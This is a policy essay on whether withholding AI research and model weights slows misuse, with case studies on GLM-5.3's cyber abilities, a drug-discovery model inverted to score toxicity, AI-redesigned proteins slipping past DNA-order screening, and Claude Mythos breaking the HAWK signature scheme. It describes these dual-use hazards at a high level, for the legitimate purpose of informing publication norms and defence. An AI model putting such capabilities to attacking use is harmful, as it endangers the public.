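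Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these harder cases, because many of its misuses exploit people's habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects machine-made content helps less than it seems to. The team behind Grover, the language model whose code the Brown students reused, found that an attacker could run Grover's articles through a detector and keep only those that passed. The detector then performed poorly on these articles unless the team retrained it on many of them.

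They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security and left out the other benefits of open science, which belong in $B$ and could outweigh the harm.

Since then, AI models have become good at finding software flaws, so some of the most worrying misuse now involves problems that programmers can fix. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that automated tools have been better than humans at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and people came to use them mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

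But a security fix protects only users who have installed it, and an attacker with a capable model can learn about the flaw from the published fix. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

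### What defenders do with the time

Multiplying the months of delay by the monthly harm gives an estimate of how much harm withholding a model prevents. This works for steady harms such as fraud, where a year's delay prevents a year of the fraud the model would have enabled. It works badly for a single planned attack, because the attacker may just carry it out a year later. In that case, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

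In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model to when that ability becomes widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach the operators of power grids and other infrastructure about the coming attacks, build the best models into ordinary security software, and plan how to recover. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

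She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a new ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparations start sooner. She supports limited delays but opposes any attempt to indefinitely block an ability's spread, because the controls would have to become increasingly intrusive as the ability got cheaper to reproduce.

Bernardi and colleagues divide preparations into three kinds. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training employees or limiting how many of them can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage afterwards, and a company can prepare for that by planting false documents among the real ones.

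Defenders' preparation during a delay can prevent more harm than the delay itself. In the $200 million example, total harm is $10 million a month once everyone has the model. The delay prevents $75 million of harm. If defenders also used a year to prepare, and this cut the monthly harm by a fifth for the next five years, it would prevent another $120 million, but there would be no extra benefit if they did nothing.

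Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is evidence that defenders can use a few months well, but it comes from the company that decided to restrict access, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

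Defenders elsewhere may use the time badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that still have weak defences. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, partly because building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier for a government than building resilience.

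Toner also worries that if AI advances very quickly, society may face several new threats at once, with too little time to prepare for any of them. Or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### What an announcement gives away

Defenders can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore counts the time available to prepare from when a lab tells governments about a dangerous ability, not from when the lab develops it. If a lab keeps an ability secret for six months and malicious actors obtain it nine months after the lab did, society has three months to prepare.

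Yet an announcement also helps rivals. Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up the development of models like GPT-3. DeepMind and Google needed only to learn that such a model was worth building, and the technical details mattered less. Cottier estimated that publishing all of a GPT-3-like model's training settings saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute cost (90% confidence interval 1–20%), and that using OpenAI's settings saved EleutherAI about a month. A lab that announces a breakthrough but withholds the weights may therefore already have given its strongest competitors the information most useful to them.

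That is a serious objection if the aim is to slow those competitors. It matters less if the aim is to stop fraud, because a criminal group that reads about GPT-3 still can't train a model like it. Cottier was mainly concerned with which companies would lead the development of much more powerful AI, so he considered insights more important to keep private than trained models. Someone worried about criminals would probably give priority to protecting the weights. The two concerns are connected, however, because a competitor that catches up sooner may publish its weights sooner.

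A lab can delay announcing a result. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months. Both companies seemed to do this partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, although he did not estimate by how much. He also thought another group would have taken about six months to make the same discoveries if nobody had published the GPT-3 paper or the related research on scaling.

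These delays are a problem for premise 4 because they involved keeping an idea secret, and an idea is free to copy once people know it. Secrecy can therefore protect a result whatever its training cost, but only until someone else has the same idea. Cottier gave a range of 1 to 18 months for the six-month estimate and warned that many of his estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten. In 2020, secrecy mostly held back large laboratories, since criminals couldn't have afforded the training run even if they had the paper.

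Warning defenders can also alert rivals, but a lab can partly avoid this by telling only governments and a few security teams in private. Anthropic instead announced Mythos Preview publicly while restricting access to it, so other developers knew at once that such a model was possible.

### When another developer publishes its weights

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that anyone has been able to download the weights since 28 August. A month later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived.

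A single release like this can end the protection for everyone, as BLOOM's did for models of GPT-3's class. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer can't monitor how people use published weights or ban an abusive user. Users still have to pay for hardware. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, a hurdle Cornelißen calls brutal, though three H100s have enough and rent for about $8 an hour.

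It is less clear that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a report by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. Cornelißen reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding flaws and worse at exploiting them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's head start may therefore have lasted longer than its researchers suggest.

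Several measurements of this kind give a rough idea of how long a lab can expect to be ahead.

| Source | Open-weight models measured | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 finding | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 |
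| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 |

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test and on how the lag is measured. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test a single skill, but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a whole network. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results may not carry over to well-protected companies. *How far behind are open models* counts a gap as closed only when an open model passes a score that a closed model had reached earlier, and one of its comparisons gives a lag of about 10 months.

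All of these estimates are between three and ten months, even though frontier models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. GPT-2 had a little over six months of protection when a training run cost about $50,000. Protection depends on cost relative to what rivals can spend, and their budgets have grown too. For the most capable models, it therefore lasts until a developer that can afford to catch up and is willing to publish has done both.

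Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience if restricting access gains only a few months. They call restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make restriction ineffective at once, and the damage would be worse if everyone had relied on it instead of preparing. They still accept that a short delay can help defenders and, like Toner, would judge a delay largely by what people do with it, so the two arguments are compatible.

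Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a lab may as well publish because somebody else soon will, since every developer could use the same excuse. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Z.ai's two-week pause shows that even a company that intends to publish may accept some delay for safety. But Anthropic can't make Z.ai follow its example. A lab that plans around an adaptation buffer has to predict what other developers will actually do, and its own training costs are only a rough guide to when they will catch up.

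## Hazardous results that need little compute to reproduce

Some hazardous results involve no large training run. A small team can produce them in days with free software and public data, and so can many of the people who read about them. Withholding achieves almost nothing for some of these results, as Premise 4 implies it does for all of them, but others are well protected until someone discloses them.

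### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, uses AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. One of its models proposes and scores new molecules, penalizing those it predicts to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how people could misuse such software. The chief executive, Sean Ekins, and one of his scientists, Fabio Urbina, had never considered the question. To prepare the talk, they changed the model's scoring so that it rewarded toxicity.

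Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a drug discovery model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, using public data and a 2015 Mac. Some were known chemical weapons, although they were not in the model's training data. Many of the new ones had a higher predicted toxicity than one of the deadliest nerve agents. Renting an H100, which is much faster, costs about $16 for six hours.

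The team made none of the molecules and stopped before narrowing down the list. Urbina told The Verge that some of the predictions would be wrong and that making a chemical is another barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, pointed out to Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory often failed in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it makes weapons easier to develop.

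Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They left out details of the method and showed them only to the reviewers. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more details.

These precautions probably delayed attackers very little. Urbina estimated that someone who could program and knew some machine learning could build a similar system in a weekend. Few attackers were in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to produce it themselves, because anyone who can make one of these chemicals could probably find a programmer.

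The most useful thing the team published in the article was the idea that a model built to avoid harm can also be used to search for it. Urbina said they had wavered over whether to publish. They went ahead because they found nobody discussing the risk, and because a hostile group might already have been thinking along the same lines. The article got officials' attention, and in his slides Ekins lists contacts with the White House, the FBI and international bodies concerned with chemical weapons. But he also asks there whether the article should have been published.

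### Inferring a private trait from photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University faced a similar decision in 2017. Their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), tested whether software could tell from photographs whether someone was gay. They trained the software on more than 35,000 images from a public database of people who had stated their orientation. When shown one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges did little better than chance.

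Those percentages make the software sound more reliable than it would be in use. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the software ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are not. A government that persecutes gay people might not be deterred by that many mistakes.

Kosinski and Wang used existing facial-recognition software, which turns a face into a list of numbers, and then applied standard statistical methods to the numbers. They argue that because these tools already existed, publishing gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. They add that companies already held patents on similar uses of faces, while the people at risk knew nothing about this. The argument is convincing about the tools, but readers also learned that the idea works, and nobody can know how many governments learned this from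 the paper.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study: Machine Learning Models Are Capable of Predicting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, a dissertation finished in November 2018, rebuilt two models from the original study with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. The better one was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. The result for men was well below the original 91%, but that figure came from five photographs of each man. Leuner needed neither the original photographs nor the original software, so withholding them would not have stopped him.

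Critics also questioned what the software had learned. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which a few yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves worked almost as well as the software. The critics concluded that the privacy concerns had more to do with mass surveillance than with AI. If they are right, keeping the study secret would have protected people even less, since the danger comes mainly from the huge photo collections that companies and governments already have.

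### Testing the checks on DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom DNA from suppliers, which screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether this screening could recognise versions of a dangerous protein redesigned with open-source AI software. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences in the first test passed the screening at four suppliers. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, read the draft paper at a workshop that October and advised the researchers not to distribute it.

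They spent most of the next two years working on a fix with suppliers and the makers of screening software. Wittmann, Horvitz and ten colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reports that thousands of altered versions had passed the original checks. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz describes software updates that greatly improved detection, particularly of the versions most likely to work like the original proteins.

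Premise 4 is wrong in this case. Anyone could download the design tools, so the result was easy to reproduce, yet keeping it quiet was clearly worthwhile. The first technical report is dated 27 October 2023, so the researchers kept the details from the public for about 23 months. Meta took equally long to replicate GPT-3 and spent millions of dollars doing it. The two delays are not quite comparable, because somebody else may have found the gap in the screening without announcing it. But the suppliers used the time to close most of the gap, which made the delay far more valuable than you would expect from how easy the test was to repeat.

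### How open and how cheap biological AI tools are

Studies often use as little compute as these did. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Language models extracted most of the information from the papers, and people checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

| What the developers provide | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
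| Public training data | 46% |
| Public training code | 28% |
| Public weights | 23% |
| Access only through an online interface for programs | 3.8% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leaving out frontier language models | 1.4% |

Only 23% of the developers release weights, but withholding them is a weak barrier when training is cheap. The few models with compute estimates took between $10^{17}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, which would cost between about 20 cents and $2.2 million at the October 2026 rental price and 35% utilisation. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. About a fifth of the models were made by further training an existing model, most often ESM-2, which costs even less than training from scratch.

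Epoch AI considers the supply and quality of data a bigger constraint on these tools than compute. An earlier survey of over 360 models, described by Villalobos and Atanasov in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that scaling was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. Newer tools, like older ones, can therefore take little compute to train. The compute used to train a tool may also be a poor indicator of its risk, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that legal reporting rules based on compute could miss the dangerous tools.

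Many of these tools have no obvious dangerous use, so the low share with safeguards is less alarming than it looks. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives a better idea of the problem. Researchers at RAND (a US think tank) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading tools by how much they could help someone do harm. They rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning the tool needs individual assessment. Eight of the red tools were fully open source.

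Even a red rating describes only what a tool might contribute, not what a person could accomplish with it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), on a report by the US National Academies, notes that present models have a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. A tool's safeguards may also achieve little. Epoch AI did not test whether any safeguards worked, and an outsider can undo some of them with little compute, such as the filtering of training data for an open-weight model.

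Universities build most biological tools, whereas a handful of companies build frontier language models. Withholding these biological tools would therefore need the cooperation of hundreds of research groups, many of which have never had to think about misuse.

### Methods and pieces of information

In the original argument, every result is something an outsider has to reproduce. This is true of a method, such as a way of training a language model or classifying faces, because someone who reads the description still has to write the code, find the data and run the computation. That takes a weekend and a few hours of computing for Urbina's method, but it took millions of dollars for GPT-3.

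Other results are pieces of information, such as the structure of a molecule, a flaw in a program or an attack on a cipher. Someone who learns the information doesn't have to repeat the work of discovering it, so the difficulty of that work is its only protection. Using the information may still be expensive, since a person who knows a molecule's structure has to make the chemical.

Anthropic's work on HAWK is a good example. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check who sent a message or whether a website is genuine. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

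Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, whose security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they hadn't established whether that was possible. Several copies of the model collaborated, reading published research and running experiments. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work.

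The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the promised security.

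An outsider's compute bill is $F + (1 - s)E$, where $F$ is the cost of the final run, $E$ is the cost of the exploration, and $s$ is the share of the exploration the outsider can skip. For the HAWK attack, $F$ is close to zero and $E$ is about $100,000. Before the attack was disclosed, an outsider who could skip none of the exploration would have had to pay about $100,000. Anthropic then published a full description with working code, which raised $s$ to 1 and reduced the bill to almost nothing.

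A model's weights are also information in this sense. Premise 4 is therefore a special case of a more general rule that withholding a result protects it more when the result is harder to obtain without the disclosure. Obtaining weights independently takes mostly compute and data. Finding a flaw in a cipher used to take mainly scarce human expertise, and reviewers missed HAWK's weakness for years, which suggests that finding such a flaw was very hard.

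AI is making it possible to buy that expertise. A criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a search like Anthropic's if it had access to a good enough model. Anthropic reports that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A flaw that was safely hidden in 2025 may therefore have been cheap to find in 2026, even though the cipher hadn't changed.

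The $100,000 makes discovery look easier than it is for someone who doesn't know where to look, because it is the price of a search that succeeded. Anthropic's work on several other ciphers and related algorithms produced improvements of less than tenfold, and an attacker might pay for many such searches before finding a useful flaw.

Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in about a week. Two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the method was correct, because nobody could run the attack in practice. They could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, which made it much easier to verify. An attacker has the same advantage, since a flaw that can be exploited in practice can usually be tested too.

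The AES work also shows why even the existence of a flaw is worth keeping secret. In its first attempts, the model concluded that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on the known attacks, and stopped. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. An announcement that someone has broken a particular cipher would give other people a reason to keep trying, and to keep their models working on the problem.

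### What can still protect a cheap result

A researcher who finds a dangerous result that takes little compute to reproduce can keep it secret. Secrecy works well for information that was hard to discover, but it does little to protect a method that many people could think of. It also prevents everyone else from preparing. Chemical-weapons officials could not have discussed Urbina's result if his team had kept it secret, and gay people could not have learned about the risk that Kosinski and Wang found if the pair had not published it.

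Researchers can also publish most of a result and leave out the dangerous part. Epoch AI released its database of biological models without the information about safeguards, because that information would have given readers a convenient list of unprotected tools. It shares the information only with people who have a legitimate interest. This is a modest barrier, because Epoch AI gathered the information from published papers and explained how it had searched them.

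Warning defenders first works best when a few identifiable people can fix the problem. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and companies, and published it on 28 July. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew their scheme. He considers the episode encouraging because the review process caught the flaw in time. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the attack endangered no users and everyone could benefit from its publication.

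A similar flaw in a cipher that protects billions of people would be much harder to handle. Researchers would have to tell enough engineers to replace the cipher everywhere, and every additional person who knew could leak the flaw. Anthropic asks what to do in that situation but does not answer. Nothing like a software update can remove the risk from photographs. Kosinski and Wang doubt that even good privacy laws would protect everyone, and think that the safety of gay people ultimately depends on tolerance and human rights.

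Managed access is a compromise between withholding hazardous information and publishing it. Wittmann's team placed its sensitive data and software with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. *Science* agreed to publish the paper on these terms, and Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement for hazardous information before. Other scientists can still check the work if IBBIS grants them access.

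The arrangement suits information such as a set of sequences that got past the screening, but it is less effective for a tool that an outsider can rebuild. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers and open software. Developers also have to decide which tools to restrict. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that they can't do this sensibly until security experts describe the threats more clearly. Without that guidance, developers may restrict useful tools and overlook dangerous ones.

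Biological and chemical designs have one more barrier, because somebody has to turn them into a physical substance. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls DNA synthesis a key choke point for this reason. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order provides protection even if the design took almost no compute and is already public. Refusing such orders is probably the best defence against biological designs that need little compute, since it doesn't depend on hundreds of research groups withholding their results.

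Screening of DNA orders has gaps. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) discusses machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, wants several layers of control, and notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of such machines to screen their customers too. Screening also looks for similarities to known dangers, so it could miss a dangerous protein that resembles none of them. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an outside expert named predicting entirely new dangerous proteins as a significant future challenge.

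Controls on chemicals are less complete. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes a warning from Urbina's team that companies that make molecules to order face few checks on new, extremely toxic ones. But governments monitor many ingredients of known chemical weapons, and making a new weapon still takes skill and equipment. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures against biological weapons, aimed at different kinds of attacker, so no single measure has to stop everyone. Physical controls can't help with a broken cipher or a program that classifies faces, because an attacker needs only a computer.

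## The case for moving restraint from small findings to frontier models

Under Premise 5, researchers should reserve restraint for expensive results. The argument for this starts with the benefits of open science besides security, which Shevlane and Dafoe say include economic growth, cooperation between countries, more civilian control over science and an easier way to see what research money achieves. Withholding a result gives up some of these benefits, so researchers should do it only where it achieves something.

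If anyone can repeat a finding within a week, withholding it prevents at most a week of harm, however dangerous the finding is. Most groups need many months to obtain a frontier model, so withholding one prevents far more harm.

A developer can also restrict a model while still serving most of its users, by selling the model's answers and keeping the weights private. This isn't possible with a new research method, because anyone who reads a full description of the method can use it.

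Restraint at the frontier also involves fewer people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules for the largest models place little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Withholding biological AI tools, by contrast, would need the cooperation of hundreds of research groups.

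One weakness of the argument is that withholding a frontier model may deprive honest users of much more than withholding a small finding would, because many more people want to use the model. The argument therefore supports keeping the weights private better than it supports keeping everyone outside the company from using the model.

### Why cheap hazards may need more care before publication

The same facts can also support keeping restraint on small findings. If a dangerous result is cheap to reproduce, withholding the model or data won't stop others from reproducing it once it is public. A company that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it, add safeguards or close the service. Someone who publishes a cheap method has no such control afterwards, so the decision to publish needs more care.

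Suppose a result has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is harmless, releasing it is worth $2 million. If it is dangerous, a permanent release does $50 million of harm and no good, but a developer that can close access stops the harm at $5 million. A three-month review always reveals the danger and costs $200,000 in delayed benefits. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

| | Release at once | Review first |
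|---|---|---|
| Cheap method, which nobody can take back | −$3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Model behind an interface the developer can close | $1.3 million | $1.6 million |

The review adds $4.8 million for the cheap method and only $0.3 million for the model. These numbers are invented, and they are biased towards caution because they are based on the assumptions that reviewers always recognise a danger and that nobody else publishes the method in the meantime. If another group were about to publish it, the review would achieve much less.

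The case for restraint also depends on whether a result is easy to discover or only easy to use once discovered. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases. Ready-made code for attacking a program helps even people with almost no skill. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps nearly everyone else, including strong researchers. A result that is very hard to discover and very easy to use therefore helps the widest range of attackers.

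Premise 5 is good advice about results that many people could find for themselves, such as reversing the goal of a drug-discovery model, but bad advice about a flaw that took rare expertise to find and takes only a laptop to exploit. It also works better as a rule about lasting secrecy than as a rule about caution in general. A researcher can accept it and still spend months warning defenders before publishing a hazard that takes few resources to exploit, as Wittmann and Horvitz did with the gap in DNA screening.

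### What OpenAI and Anthropic withheld, and why

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, but it never released the weights of GPT-3. In June 2020 it began offering access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to a model on the company's computers. In its announcement, OpenAI said it chose this approach because sales would help pay for research, most smaller companies would struggle to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights.

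Only the last of these is about safety. In September 2020 OpenAI also gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company, an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Safety might explain why OpenAI restricted licensing so tightly, but exclusivity also has obvious commercial value. OpenAI had at least published GPT-3's design and main training settings, so other researchers could learn from the work even if they couldn't repeat it.

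With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the method too. Its March 2023 technical report gives test results but not the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, though he expected safety to become more important.

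The choice of what to withhold fits his account. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has is no use to a fraudster, but it is very useful to a rival with enough chips for a frontier run, which can then skip part of the exploration. There is a safety case for slowing such rivals, since one of them may later publish its weights, but that motive is hard to tell apart from an ordinary wish to stay ahead.

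Safety explains more of Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The company concluded that general access could speed up attacks as well as defence, so it offered the model only to selected partners for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare.

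Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

A company that sells access loses revenue when it turns customers away, so the safety explanation is more believable than it was for GPT-4. But the restriction also made the model harder for rivals to distil, and the publicity probably helped Anthropic. The system card describes the training data only in general terms and leaves out the model's size and training compute, an omission that cyber defence doesn't explain.

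General access came nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, at twice the price of its Opus models. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version for trusted partners, but passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. These included certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, and requests that could help someone distil the model. Anthropic accepted that some requests from legitimate scientific work would also go to the weaker model at first.

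The first three safeguards are plainly about safety. The one against distillation also protects Anthropic's business, although the company argues that distilled copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Stratechery asks why a company that considers Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all. It finds Anthropic's behaviour understandable given the economics, and thinks the company is unusual mainly in how it justifies its actions.

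### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have also used training compute to single out expensive models. The price of each run in the table assumes the October 2026 rental price of an H100 and 35% utilisation.

| Law | Threshold | Price of such a run | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | Notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model |
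| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $220 million | Publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical incidents within 15 days; developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $220 million | Publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |

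California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also used $10^{26}$ FLOP as the threshold for reporting to the government.

These laws mostly require developers to disclose more, to regulators or to the public, and none orders them to withhold a model. The EU's security requirement comes closest to supporting secrecy, because it requires developers to protect their models from theft. The thresholds also exclude nearly everyone else. Even Apertus, the large open model from two Swiss universities, was trained with only 63% of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

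Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the $10^{25}$ figure creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the duties that follow. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

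*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence of using a compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, which isn't possible with a test of the finished model. Compute providers can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets, and a developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model. Training above the threshold is also expensive, so the rules don't affect small developers.

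Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, because some large models are harmless and some small ones, such as certain biological tools trained with little compute, are dangerous. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and the results should determine which precautions the developer must take. They leave the small models to other rules.

Critics object that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed $10^{26}$. Regulators might not be able to supervise so many. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing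 so. The Act requires an update when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the text in force at the end of July still had the original figure.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if models of a given size turn out to be safe, or the rules start to burden small developers, that would be a reason to raise it.

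A second criticism concerns inference, or running a model after training. A developer can make a model more capable at this stage by letting it reason longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ if it can use much more compute for each answer. At the same rental price, that would cut the cost of training from $220 million to $2.2 million, although the user would pay more for every answer. None of the regimes the paper examines imposes duties based on inference compute.

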